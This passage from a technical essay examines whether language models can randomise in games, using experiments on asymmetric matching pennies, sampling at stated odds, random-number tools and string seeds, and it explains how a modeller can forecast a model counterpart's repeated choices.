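Foster wrote 12 prompt variants for each combination, using three pairs of letters to name the actions (J and F, K and Q, W and Z), both ways of assigning the letters, and both listing orders. Each open-weight model gave 40 valid replies per variant and each commercial model gave 10, each in a fresh conversation. This produced 8,640 game decisions for each open-weight model in each reasoning mode and 2,160 for each commercial model. After pooling the three base prizes, the margin of error for a share near one half is about 2.6 percentage points for an open-weight model and 5.2 for a commercial one.

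The open-weight models played once with reasoning off, replying with a single letter, and once with reasoning on. The commercial models always reasoned. Foster also gave the models a task with stated odds and, in some treatments, a random-number tool. The results below come from the game without the tool.

### Immediate answers: three different kinds of 50%

The table below splits the variance in Row's choice at k = 2, with reasoning off, a base prize of $100 and temperature 1. A *pooled share* is the frequency of an action averaged over prompt variants, copies or versions. The pooled shares are Foster's, and the other columns are calculated from the shares Foster published for each variant.

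| Model | Pooled share of Top | Variance within variants | Variance between variants | Part between variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 50.0% | 0 | 0.250 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 48.8% | 0.109 | 0.141 | 56% |
| Nemotron | 51.7% | 0.219 | 0.030 | 12% |

All three pooled shares are close to the equilibrium of 50%, but the behaviour behind them is very different. Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies to every variant that listed Top first, and in none of the replies to variants that listed it second. Its choice never varied within a prompt, so the population reading fits, and a modeller who can see the listing order can predict the choice.

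Qwen3.8 usually favoured the first action too, but on most prompts it sometimes chose the second. Its share of Top ranged from 0% to 90% across the variants. Its replies combine literal mixing with a population of prompts, because the model chooses randomly between the actions with odds that depend on the prompt. Nemotron came closest to literal mixing at even odds, but it chose Top 82.5% of the time when Top was called Z and came first, and 17.5% of the time when Top was called W and came second.

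People often mistake a pooled share for mixing. This is especially easy to do at k = 2, because Foster's design forces the pooled share to be about one half. Swapping both players' actions leaves this game unchanged, so a prompt in which J means Top and comes first is word for word the same as one in which F means Top and comes second. If the model always answers J, Foster counts those replies as Top under one assignment and as Bottom under the other.

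Gemma 4 produced the same misleading figure at k = 4, where the game no longer has that symmetry. At the $100 base prize, it again chose the action listed first in every immediate reply as Row, so its pooled share of Top was exactly 50%. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that the model was playing the equilibrium strategy, but an application that always listed Top first would have recorded 100% Top.

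The prompt variant often affected immediate answers. At k = 4 and k = 8, the three models, three base prizes and two roles make 36 cases, and in 35 of them Foster's chi-square tests ruled out equal odds on all 12 variants. Prize size could also affect choices, although multiplying every prize by ten doesn't change the equilibrium. As Column at k = 8, Gemma 4 chose Left in 20.8% of replies at $10, 39.8% at $100 and 24.8% at $1,000. Because there was no consistent trend, Foster concludes that the amount affected choices as a detail of presentation, not as an incentive.

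Raising the temperature made replies to the same prompt vary more, but the increase was much larger for Qwen3.8 than for Gemma 4. Foster counted a prompt as pure if at least 95% of its replies chose the same action. Qwen3.8's pure prompts fell from 122 of 216 at temperature 0.25 to 2 at temperature 1.25, while Gemma 4's fell from 201 at 0.25 to 152 at 1.5. The extra randomness pushed choices towards one half whether or not that was the equilibrium. When Gemma 4 played Column at k = 8, its share of Left choices rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the equilibrium of 12.5%.

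### Answers after reasoning

With reasoning on, all six models responded strongly to Row's own prize. These shares pool the prompt variants and base prizes:

| Model | Top, k = 2 | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 2 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 50.2% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 50.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 49.3% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
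| Nemotron | 50.1% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 50.1% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Haiku | 49.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 49.7% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Luna | 49.7% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 47.8% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 48.9% | 63.9% | 98.9% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At k = 8, Row chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, far above the equilibrium of 50% and close to the 96% of students who did so in Goeree and Holt's experiment. At 99.7% the total variance is 0.003, so there is hardly any randomness to locate, and a pure strategy describes the play well. Foster's tests reject the equilibrium probabilities for every reasoning model in both roles at k = 4 and k = 8.

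The shares near 50% at k = 2 have a different cause. As Row, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, Qwen3.8 in 1,432 and Nemotron in 1,438. Each commercial model did so in at least 348 of 360 replies. When the payoffs gave the models no reason to prefer one action, listing order determined their choice. Reasoning made Qwen3.8 and Nemotron more predictable here than they were when answering immediately. The population reading now fits all six models.

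A pooled share can mislead at other values of k too. As Column, Nemotron chose Left in 47.4% of replies at k = 4, but across its Column replies it picked the first-listed action 95.5% of the time. Gemma 4 came closer to literal mixing as Column. At k = 4 and a base prize of $100, it chose Left in 19.2% of replies, with a range of 10% to 27.5% across the 12 variants. By the same calculation as before, only about 2% of the variance lies between variants, which is what sampling error alone would produce. Letters and order made little difference, but repeated runs of the same prompt led to different actions.

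The written reasoning suggests where that variation entered. Foster read 68 replies, sampled at random from selected models and roles at k = 4 and k = 8. In all 48 replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku, the model worked on the equilibrium mix and then justified a single action, though Haiku miscalculated its own odds in two replies and left them unfinished in one. As Column, Gemma 4 and Haiku justified Right by citing its larger weight in the equilibrium mix, and Left by using the players' joint earnings to break a tie. In one reply as Row, Gemma 4 wrote that equilibrium would mean flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

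When Gemma 4 plays Column, the random draw therefore seems to determine which argument the model writes, and that argument determines its action. A modeller who knows only the prompt faces something close to a literal mixed strategy. If the modeller could read the reasoning before choosing, the probability would instead express their belief about a choice that was nearly settled.

Gemini as Row at k = 4 comes closest to the modeller's 70% log, with Top in 63.9% of replies. At the $100 base prize, about 9% of the variance lies between variants, again no more than sampling error would produce with 10 replies each, but this doesn't rule out a prompt effect. In Foster's figures, added up by listing order, Gemini chose Top in 44 of 60 replies when it was listed first and 30 of 60 when it was listed second. The gap is only suggestive, because comparisons chosen after seeing the data will sometimes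 show a difference by chance, but it is large enough to justify further runs. If the gap is real, Gemini mixes in both orders, but at different odds.

Gemini's choice depended on its forecast of the opponent. In eight of the ten Row replies Foster read, Gemini judged Left likely enough to make Top worthwhile. In the other two, it predicted that Column would expect Row to chase the large prize, and chose Bottom. Gemini may also have drawn on knowledge of the original study, since it named Goeree or Holt in its reasoning summary or visible reply in 42% of Row replies at k = 4 and a base prize of $100. Its behaviour may therefore differ in an unfamiliar game with the same structure.

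A written argument can't establish what caused a choice. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) recorded the internal activity of four open-weight models as they played 144 two-player games. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 chose the same action in 555 of 576 matched cases, but internal signals of the payoff incentive were more strongly linked to choices in the instruction-tuned version. Repeated prompting can therefore find where outputs diverge without identifying the computation that produced them.

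GPT-OSS reasons before it answers. Ferraz and colleagues recorded its internal activity only after the reasoning, and they interpret the recordings as reflecting a choice the model had already formed. If Gemma 4 works similarly, its answer should vary little when resampled with the reasoning held fixed. A modeller can run that test on an open-weight model. The providers of the three commercial models return only summaries of the reasoning, so an outsider can measure how often the action changes but can't hold the full reasoning fixed.

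## Checking whether the model can choose at stated odds

Gemma 4's choices as Column varied between runs of the same prompt, but this doesn't show that the model could have chosen Left half the time, or 70% of the time, if the game had required it. To play a mixed strategy on purpose, a model has to select the right odds and then act at those odds, and Foster tests these two abilities separately. The second ability is easy to test alone, because a modeller can tell the model what the odds should be.

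### Stating the odds and counting the answers

The prompt offers two actions, J and F, and tells the model to choose J with probability 0.7 and F with probability 0.3. There is no opponent and no prize. The modeller sends the prompt many times, each time in a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answers and balance them, and compares the share of J with 70%. With n replies at probability p, the standard error of the share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 replies at 0.7, that is 4.6 percentage points, so if the model chooses at the stated odds, the share of J will usually fall between 61% and 79%.

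Testing a single target can mislead, because a model that always answers J is off by one point when the stated probability of J is 99%, but by 30 points when it is 70%. Foster therefore used nine targets (1%, 10%, 25%, a third, a half, two thirds, 75%, 90% and 99%), varied the letters and their order as in the game, and averaged the absolute errors. A model that always takes the likelier action, and splits evenly at even odds, would have a mean error of 15.4 points. A model that draws exactly at the stated odds would still have a mean error of about 2.5 points with 120 replies per target, and 1.3 points with 480, because of sampling error.

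### A jump at one half

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and sent each prompt 100 times. At p = 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1 in 2% of replies. It almost never answered 1 when p was below one half and almost always did when p was above it. Seven other models showed the same pattern. Raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum of 2 had essentially no effect.

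Preferences for particular words affected the answers at even odds, but a shift of one percentage point was enough to override them. At 50% each, Gemini strongly favoured "sun" over "moon". When the stated probability of the first-listed word fell to 49%, Gemini never chose it in any of the 11 pairs tested. But with three options, at stated probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the share of replies giving the 50% option ranged from 0% to 100% across five models, so a modeller can't always assume that a model will choose the most likely option.

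Working out the right odds didn't help models follow them either. In one of Yang and Zhang's tasks, the model had to assign an ambiguous fragment of genetic sequence to gene A or gene B, knowing that 1,000 earlier fragments had matched A and 1,500 had matched B. All five models tested correctly reasoned that they should answer A 40% of the time, but then almost never answered A.

Foster's newer models behave similarly. The table gives their mean errors in percentage points across the nine targets. One column covers a treatment where the model can choose using a *randomiser*, an external tool that returns random numbers.

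| Model | Immediate answers | After reasoning | Reasoning with randomiser | Exact drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron | 29.8 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Haiku | not run | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Luna | not run | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini | not run | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

After reasoning without the tool, every model scores 15.4 or a little more, as a model would if it always took the likelier action and also had some bias at even odds. The individual replies fit that description. At unequal odds, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini took the likelier action every time. Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in all but 46 of 3,840. At even odds, Gemini chose the action named in the instruction in 35% of replies when the prompt listed that action first and 67% when it came second, so its overall rate was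 51% despite this bias.

Nemotron's immediate answers failed in another way, favouring the named action whatever the stated probability. It chose that action 56% of the time when told to choose it 1% of the time. Qwen3.8 came closest to drawing at the stated odds. It chose the named action in 31% of immediate replies when told to choose it a third of the time, but in 89% when told to choose it two thirds of the time.

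### Why a higher temperature doesn't fix it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, examined the token scores behind such answers. Told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. With the probabilities swapped, it answered B in all 200, so the instruction changed which answer it gave but did not make it mix the two.

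When the model was told to mix at 70/30 odds, the gap between the two scores was 14.75 nats. At temperature 1, each nat, a unit on the natural logarithm scale, multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Without the instruction, the gap was 6.50 nats, so asking the model to mix made its choice less random.

Since temperature divides the gap, 14 nats mean odds of about 1.2 million to 1 at temperature 1, and still about 1,100 to 1 at temperature 2, the highest setting GPT-4o's interface accepts. Odds of 70 to 30 require:

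exp(14 / T) = 0.7 / 0.3

T = 14 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 14 / 0.847 ≈ 16.5

The measured gap of 14.75 requires a temperature of about 17.4. Even if the interface accepted that temperature, it would be wrong for other targets. When GPT-4o had to choose among three options at 50%, 30% and 20%, its top two scores were 3.75 nats apart, and a temperature of about 7 would bring them to odds of 5 to 3.

High temperatures also make irrelevant tokens more likely. Foster dropped Qwen3.8's immediate answers at temperature 1.5 and Gemma 4's at 2 because 13% to 15% of their replies in the game were invalid. Below those limits, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 reduced Qwen3.8's mean error on the stated-odds task from 17.6 points to 9.1. Gemma 4's error barely changed, and when the odds were unequal, the model chose the likelier action in all 23,040 immediate replies across six temperatures.

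### What instruction tuning changes

To mix 70/30 at temperature 1, a model needs a gap of only 0.85 nats. Jang and colleagues link the much larger gaps to instruction tuning, which trains a base model, which only continues text, to be an assistant that follows requests. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated odds and the observed shares. With two options, this is the error in either share. Averaged over five targets, instruction tuning raised the distance from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models weren't reliable either, and all three failed on both of the unequal five-way targets.

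The base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models had none, which could explain part of the gap. Jang and colleagues also ran a test with the prompt fixed, adding varying amounts of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. Qwen2.5's error rose steadily, from 0.20 with none of the difference to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 1.25 times as much. The average probability of its most likely answer also rose, from 0.59 to 0.95. Further training on text that didn't consist of instructions had no such effect.

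It is less certain why tuning has this effect. Jang and colleagues and Yang and Zhang both suspect that the cause is training that rewards a single best answer, but neither team tested this. The failure also isn't universal. Tuning cut Llama's error at 70/30 from 15 points to 2, although the tuned model was off by 41 points on a fair coin. GPT-5.4 gave the likelier answer 77% of the time at 70/30 in one run, and was off by 13 points in another. A modeller therefore has to test the particular counterpart being modelled.

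The tuned models can still describe the odds. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a list of 20 draws or a table of probabilities in one reply, it came within 0.05 of every target. This is weak evidence when the prompt states the target, since the model can repeat it. Survey questions are a better test. On 100 opinion questions, GPT-4o's description of how Americans would answer was 0.22 away from the real results, while the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents were 0.46 away. So a counterpart's correct statement of the odds it ought to play is not evidence that it plays them.

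### Why reasoning can make the choice more certain

Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's error, from 9.1 points to 18.4. When a model answers immediately, it only needs two token scores that are close together to randomise between the options. After reasoning, its answer depends on the argument it wrote, so a 70/30 split would require about 70% of the reasoning texts to end in favour of J. But an instruction that makes J the more likely choice gives the same reason to choose J in nearly every text.

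Foster's keyword searches support the same conclusion, although they detect what a reply mentions, not what determined the answer. A statement that the model couldn't produce a random outcome appeared in 68% of Qwen3.8's replies and 88% of Nemotron's. The result of an imaginary draw appeared in 65% of Gemma 4's replies and 82% of Nemotron's.

Asking a model to imagine a random draw doesn't help much, because the results are predictable. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. Jang and colleagues also had it follow a standard sampling procedure: write out the cumulative probabilities, draw a number u between 0 and 1, and give the option whose range contains u. At 70/30 odds, it should answer A whenever u is below 0.7. Over 200 replies, its u averaged 0.46 and never exceeded 0.65, so it applied the rule correctly and answered A every time. With five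 options at unequal odds, it chose the option matching u in only 20% of replies.

### Taking the random number from a tool

Foster's randomiser returns a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the model decides whether to request one and how to use it. On the stated-odds task, the models used it in at least 99.5% of decisions. They nearly always chose the named action if the number was below the stated probability, so the tool supplied the randomness and the models only had to compare two numbers. When the stated probability was two thirds, the six models chose the named action in 65% to 70% of replies. Their mean errors fell from 15.5–18.7 points without the tool to 0.9–3.0 with it, about what sampling at exactly the stated odds would produce.

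In asymmetric matching pennies, the prompt doesn't state any odds, so the model also has to decide whether to randomise at all. These are the results for Row, whose equilibrium probability of Top is 50% for every k:

| Model | Used the tool, k = 2 | Used the tool, k = 8 | Top at k = 8, no tool | Top at k = 8, tool available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 99.7% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 55.0% |
| Nemotron | 96.8% | 92.3% | 96.9% | 52.8% |
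| Luna | 99.4% | 80.3% | 97.5% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8 | 96.1% | 54.9% | 99.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini | 100% | 37.8% | 98.9% | 78.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% |

All six models use the tool when the payoffs give them no reason to prefer one action. As the prize for Top grows, some stop using it. Gemma 4 draws exactly as instructed on the stated-odds task, but at k = 8 it plays Top and almost never uses the tool.

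Qwen3.8 played Top 73.7% of the time, close to the share in the modeller's log. If it had tossed a fair coin in the 54.9% of cases where it used the tool and played Top in the rest, its share of Top would have been 0.549 × 0.5 + 0.451, or 72.5%. So a log showing about 70% Top can come from a policy that never draws at 70/30 odds.

Using the tool doesn't guarantee the right odds. As Column at k = 8, Nemotron drew a number in 94% of decisions but chose Left 30.6% of the time instead of the equilibrium 12.5%. Foster cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random number, because the prompt with the tool has an extra paragraph describing the tool.

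How a game is described can affect whether a model sees a reason to randomise. When Yang and Zhang presented a game much like matching pennies as a start-up choosing its product against a dominant rival, the models seemed far less likely to consider a mixed strategy and instead tried to guess what the rival would expect. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote correct code for random draws when asked, but a model may not recognise that a business decision calls for one. Lingyu Yang's *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) studies strategic randomisation in a setup where the system, rather than the model, supplies the random choices.

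### Building the choice from a random string

A model can also produce usable randomness without a tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model in the prompt to write a random string and then use it to choose at the stated odds. Suppose the odds are 70% Top and 30% Bottom, and the model writes k7Qz. The standard computer codes for these characters are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing 365 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5. If the model assigns remainders 0 to 6 to Top and 7 to 9 to Bottom, it plays Top.

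Longer strings work better because the biases of individual characters tend to cancel out. Suppose each character's code is odd with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the model must choose between two options with equal probability, based on whether the sum of the codes is odd or even. After n characters, the probability of an odd sum differs from one half by ½ × 0.4ⁿ. That is 20 percentage points for one character, about half a point for five and 0.005 points for ten. Misaki and Akiba prove similar bounds for more options, and for a hashing method that works even when each character depends on the ones before it.

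The experiments covered five models. At odds of 30/70, GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt got the same score it would have gotten by giving the more likely answer in all 1,000 replies. With the string instruction, it missed the stated odds by about 12 percentage points in a typical batch of 100, a figure converted from the reported divergence measure. DeepSeek-R1, which writes much longer reasoning, missed by no more than a conventional random-number generator did.

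Jang and colleagues' step-by-step procedure failed on the same model, at the same temperature and equivalent odds, and GPT-4o collapsed to one answer under both teams' ordinary prompts. So differences in model or task don't explain why only one method worked. The step-by-step procedure probably failed because it relies on a single number, which GPT-4o places near 0.46, whereas a string collects small random differences over many tokens. Another of Jang and colleagues' prompts told the model to reason silently and give only the result, which left no text where such differences could build up. This explanation is untested, because neither team ran the other's prompt.

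Misaki and Akiba found that the string method can fail. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong, and QwQ-32B sometimes used only the string's first character, which made its choices biased again. The method still worked in rock-paper-scissors against ten bots built to exploit patterns, where a model using it averaged a score near zero and one told simply to choose at random did worse.

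An operator could instead paraphrase the prompt and shuffle the options at random. In the same experiments, this worked well at even odds but less well at unequal ones. Because this method puts the randomness in the prompt, a modeller who can see the prompt may still be able to predict the choice.

### When a modeller may assume literal mixing

A modeller may treat each choice as a fresh draw with a 70% chance of Top if the counterpart takes its random numbers from a tool or derives them from a long random string, and does so in this game as well as when told to. The modeller still has to check the odds by counting the counterpart's choices, because Nemotron used the tool and played the wrong mix. If the counterpart uses neither method, the assumption is safe only for a prompt that the modeller has sent many times at the counterpart's own settings, and that produced Top in about 70% of replies.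 Those odds apply only to that prompt and model version, and neither the equilibrium nor what the counterpart says it will do justifies extending them to a new prompt.

Otherwise, the modeller does better to read stated odds between two actions as a sign of which action the counterpart will take. Suppose the counterpart announces that it will play Top 49% of the time. At those odds, Left would earn the modeller 1.51 on average and Right would earn 1.49. But if the counterpart behaves like the models in Yang and Zhang's experiments, it will play Bottom nearly every time, so Left will earn about 2 and Right about 1.

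## Predicting the next choice in repeated encounters

The three readings give the same forecast for a single anonymous encounter. Their forecasts differ when the modeller meets the same counterpart again and remembers its earlier choice, because how much one choice reveals about the next depends on the reading.

### Three Tops in a row

Suppose the modeller is about to meet a counterpart several times with the same prompt, and gives Top a probability of 50% in the first encounter. Three hypotheses lead to that figure:

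- **Fresh fair draw.** The counterpart tosses a fair coin each time. This is literal mixing with known odds.
- **Settled choice.** The counterpart always takes the same action, and the modeller thinks Top and Bottom equally likely to be that action. This is the belief reading.
- **Unknown rate.** The counterpart draws afresh each time and plays Top at some rate p, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is a population reading, in which the counterpart is one member of a population with widely varying rates.

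The counterpart then plays Top three times. By Bayes' rule, each hypothesis gains or loses weight in proportion to the probability it gave to that result:

| Hypothesis | Probability of three Tops | Weight afterwards | Forecast for a fourth Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh fair draw | (1/2)³ = 1/8 | 1/7 | 50% |
| Settled choice | 1/2 | 4/7 | 100% |
| Unknown rate | ∫ p³ dp = 1/4 | 2/7 | 80% |

The weights assume that the modeller started with one third on each hypothesis. The 80% is the probability of four Tops divided by the probability of three, or (1/5) / (1/4). More generally, after s Tops in n encounters, the unknown-rate forecast is (s + 1) / (n + 2). The overall forecast is the weighted average:

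(1/7 × 0.5) + (4/7 × 1) + (2/7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.87

In the running game, the modeller plays Column and at first expects 1.5 from either action. After seeing Top three times, the modeller expects 1.87 from Right and 1.13 from Left.

If the fourth choice is Bottom, the settled-choice hypothesis is ruled out, and the forecast probability that the next choice is Top falls from 87% to 57%. Even a very predictable model sometimes gives a stray answer, so a careful modeller would allow for occasional slips. With a 1% slip rate, the settled-choice hypothesis keeps about 4% of the weight, and the forecast is 59%.

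The starting weights matter a lot, and one third each is only a convenience. When Gemma 4 reasoned as Row with k at 4 or 8, it chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 prompts Foster used. A modeller who expects similar behaviour might start with 80% on a settled choice and 10% on each alternative. Three observations of Top would take the forecast to 97%.

### When the count is all that matters

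None of these calculations used the order of the choices. All three hypotheses give Top-Top-Bottom the same probability as Bottom-Top-Top. A sequence is *exchangeable* when its probability depends only on how many times each action occurs.

Bruno de Finetti proved that if the modeller regards the counterpart's choices as exchangeable, however long the sequence goes on, the modeller's forecasts match those of someone who believes the counterpart draws independently at one fixed rate but is unsure what the rate is. The three hypotheses differ only in how they weight the possible rates. The fair draw puts all the weight on 1/2, the settled choice splits it between 0 and 1, and the unknown rate spreads it evenly over the whole range from 0 to 1.

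If the counterpart's choices are exchangeable, the theorem lets the modeller ignore their order, keep only a count of each of the two choices, and treat prediction as learning one number, the rate at which the counterpart makes one of them. The forecast is the same whether or not the counterpart "really" has such a rate. But the theorem assumes exchangeability, and that assumption can be false for a given counterpart.

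Exchangeability also has a consequence that the modeller can check. If the modeller's uncertainty about the rate has mean m and variance v, the probability that two choices match is

m² + (1 − m)² + 2v

With m = 1/2, the probability of a repeat is 1/2 for the fair draw, 2/3 for the unknown rate and 1 for the settled choice. Uncertainty about the rate can only make repeats more likely, so the probability of a switch never exceeds 1/2. An unknown rate therefore cannot explain a counterpart that switches on 90% of occasions over a long log.

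The condition about length is also needed. Suppose a counterpart makes only two choices, which always differ, with Top-Bottom and Bottom-Top equally likely. This pair is exchangeable, but no unknown rate could produce it, because any rate would sometimes produce two matching choices. The pattern also can't extend to a third exchangeable choice, because every pair would have to differ, and three choices between two actions must include a match.

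A language model's replies can reasonably be assumed exchangeable if every encounter starts a fresh conversation with the same prompt, model version and settings, because nothing carries over from one reply to the next. The assumption needs testing if the prompt includes a record of earlier rounds, because the input then changes each time.

### One draw per episode or one per turn

An episode is a series of linked encounters, such as one conversation or one match of many rounds. Suppose each episode has two rounds. One counterpart tosses a coin beforehand and plays either AA or BB, while another tosses a coin in each round. Both play A half the time, so a modeller can't distinguish them by counting how often each plays A over many episodes. But after seeing A in the first round, the modeller should expect A again with certainty from the first counterpart and with probability 1/2 from the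 second.

The counterpart that draws once has a mixed strategy, and the one that draws each round has a behaviour strategy. By Kuhn's theorem, each kind of strategy can reproduce the other's pattern of play. A player can copy the fresh draws with a mixed strategy by picking AA, AB, BA or BB at random before the start, and can copy the AA-or-BB pattern with a behaviour strategy by making its first choice at random and then repeating it.

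The theorem's condition, that the player never forgets what it knew or did, is called *perfect recall*. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, stress that this differs from perfect information, which means seeing everything that has happened in the game. A player can have perfect recall while knowing little about the opponent. A counterpart with no record of round one lacks perfect recall, but its two choices can still match because of something outside it, such as a prompt template that always leads to A.

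Kuhn's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, and Main and Randour show that the equivalence fails without it. Tossing a coin each round takes no memory, but copying that behaviour with a single initial draw means choosing among 1,024 plans for ten rounds, and among infinitely many for an endless game. Copying in the other direction can also require unlimited memory. Suppose a counterpart picks a rate of either 0.9 or 0.5 at the start of an episode and then plays Top at that rate, drawing afresh each round. A behaviour strategy that copies it has to play Top in each round with the probability that a well-informed modeller would forecast from the record so far. That probability keeps changing with the tally, so no fixed amount of memory is enough for an endless game.

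Kuhn's theorem doesn't determine which kind of draw a counterpart makes, so the modeller has to examine the system. A service that randomly assigns each conversation to one of two model versions draws once per episode, a model that calls a randomiser every round draws once per turn, and many systems do both.

### When averaging changes the payoff

A counterpart that plays a mixture draws one strategy before an episode and keeps it to the end. Replacing it with its turn-by-turn average, which redraws at every step, makes planning much easier. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) studies when the two give the same payoff, for players whose strategies depend on no more than a fixed number of past rounds.

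They prove that payoffs are equal in a repeated game, where players face the same payoff table every round, if the strategies in the mixture ignore the past. The result depends on their assumption that the modeller's own policy is one fixed set of odds. Suppose a counterpart in the running game picks always-Top or always-Bottom with equal probability and plays it for two rounds. A modeller who plays Right twice earns a total of 4 or 2, for an average of 3, which is also the average against a counterpart who flips a fair coin each round. A modeller who uses the first round to identify the counterpart's strategy earns 1.5 on average in that round and then 2 for certain, or 3.5 in total. Against the fair coin, the first round doesn't help predict the second, so the average total stays at 3.

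The gap grows with the length of the match. If the match never ends and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the modeller who watches earns 19.5 against the mixture, compared with the 15 expected when planning against the average.

Even a modeller who never adapts can be misled when earlier choices affect which situation comes next. Zhu and Lin show that in such games the expected payoff against a mixture can differ from that against its turn-by-turn average. Suppose the modeller makes no choices, a second round takes place only if the counterpart plays Top in the first, and the modeller wins a prize of 1 only if the counterpart plays Top again. The expected prize is 0.5 against an equal mixture of always-Top and always-Bottom, but 0.25 against the turn-by-turn average. The expected payoffs can also differ in an ordinary repeated game if the counterpart's strategies respond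 to past rounds, because the remembered past then works like a changing situation.

Finding the best response to a mixture is also harder. The modeller has to treat the counterpart's strategy as a hidden type and keep updating the probability of each type. Zhu and Lin show that the best response may need more memory than any fixed limit allows. They reduce the problem to planning with hidden information, which is undecidable in general, although nobody has settled whether this narrower version is equally hard. If the counterpart instead redraws its strategy independently each turn, the modeller needs to remember no more rounds than the counterpart does.

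### Models that see their own past choices

A language model that can read its own earlier choices tends to compensate for them in later ones. Both accounts so far assume instead that a counterpart follows some rule and draws at random as that rule specifies.

Foster tested this on the task with stated odds, where models answering separate prompts had mostly chosen the more likely action every time. Each model made ten decisions in a row. The prompt included the number of the current decision, a statement that the odds stayed the same throughout, and an ordered list of the previous choices. A control used the same sequences without the list. All the models reasoned before answering. At each stated probability, Foster ran 48 sequences for every open-weight model and 12 for every commercial one.

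At stated odds of 50/50, the list moved every model's share closer to the target:

| Model | Named action, no record | Named action, record shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 | 66% | 50% |
| Haiku | 63% | 51% |
| Luna | 94% | 55% |
| Gemini | 37% | 49% |
| Nemotron | 88% | 65% |

Five of the six models now choose each action about half the time overall, but they switch actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with 50% for a fair coin. This is far more switching than any exchangeable sequence allows over the long run. Gemma 4 divided its ten choices evenly between the two actions in every one of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 46, while a fair coin would produce an even split in only about 12 of 48.

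A modeller who ignores the order of a counterpart's choices wastes information and can also choose the worse action. Suppose a counterpart in the running game switched 90% of the time and has just played Top. Using the three hypotheses from the start of this section, the modeller would raise its forecast of another Top to 72% and play Right, which would earn 1.1 on average, whereas Left would earn 1.9.

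Nemotron failed differently. It switched in 41% of consecutive decisions, close to the roughly 45% expected from independent draws at its overall 65% share for the named action. But it chose that action eight or nine times in 26 of the 48 sequences, while independent draws at 65% would do so in about 12. In the other 22 sequences, it must have averaged only about four. The rate therefore seems to differ between sequences, although the published totals can't show whether the prompt variant or the early choices in the list caused the difference.

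At unequal odds, strict alternation can't match the target probabilities, and the models split into two groups. The commercial models and Nemotron mostly chose the likelier action. Haiku chose the less likely one in 5 of 960 decisions, Gemini in 17 and Luna in 25. Drawing at the exact odds would give 166. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 filled quotas, usually choosing the less likely action a fixed number of times per sequence. When told to choose an action one third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent draws would do so in about 12. Both models almost never chose the less likely action in the first decision of a sequence.

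A quota is easy to exploit near the end. Once the counterpart has chosen the named action three times, the modeller can expect the other action in every remaining decision. A quota filled in random order would be exchangeable within its ten decisions, like cards drawn without replacement from a pack of ten, but de Finetti's theorem wouldn't apply because it requires an infinite exchangeable sequence.

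The same correction appears when a model makes several choices in one reply. Yang and Zhang asked models for two independent answers, each to be 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise. The first answer jumped from 0 to 1 as the stated probability passed one half, just as single answers do. At a stated probability of 49%, models nearly always answered 0 and then 1, but just above one half the second answer went back to 0. With three answers, the third rose and fell more than once as the stated probability increased.

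The share of 1s across all the answers in a reply came closer to the target as the number of answers grew. Yang and Zhang measure the error on a scale where 0 means exact agreement and 1 means the share jumps from 0 to 1 as the target passes one half. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score fell from 0.50 with two answers to 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten. The ninth and tenth answers, taken individually, were still much further from the target than the average, so an operator can't get a fair draw by asking for ten answers and keeping the last.

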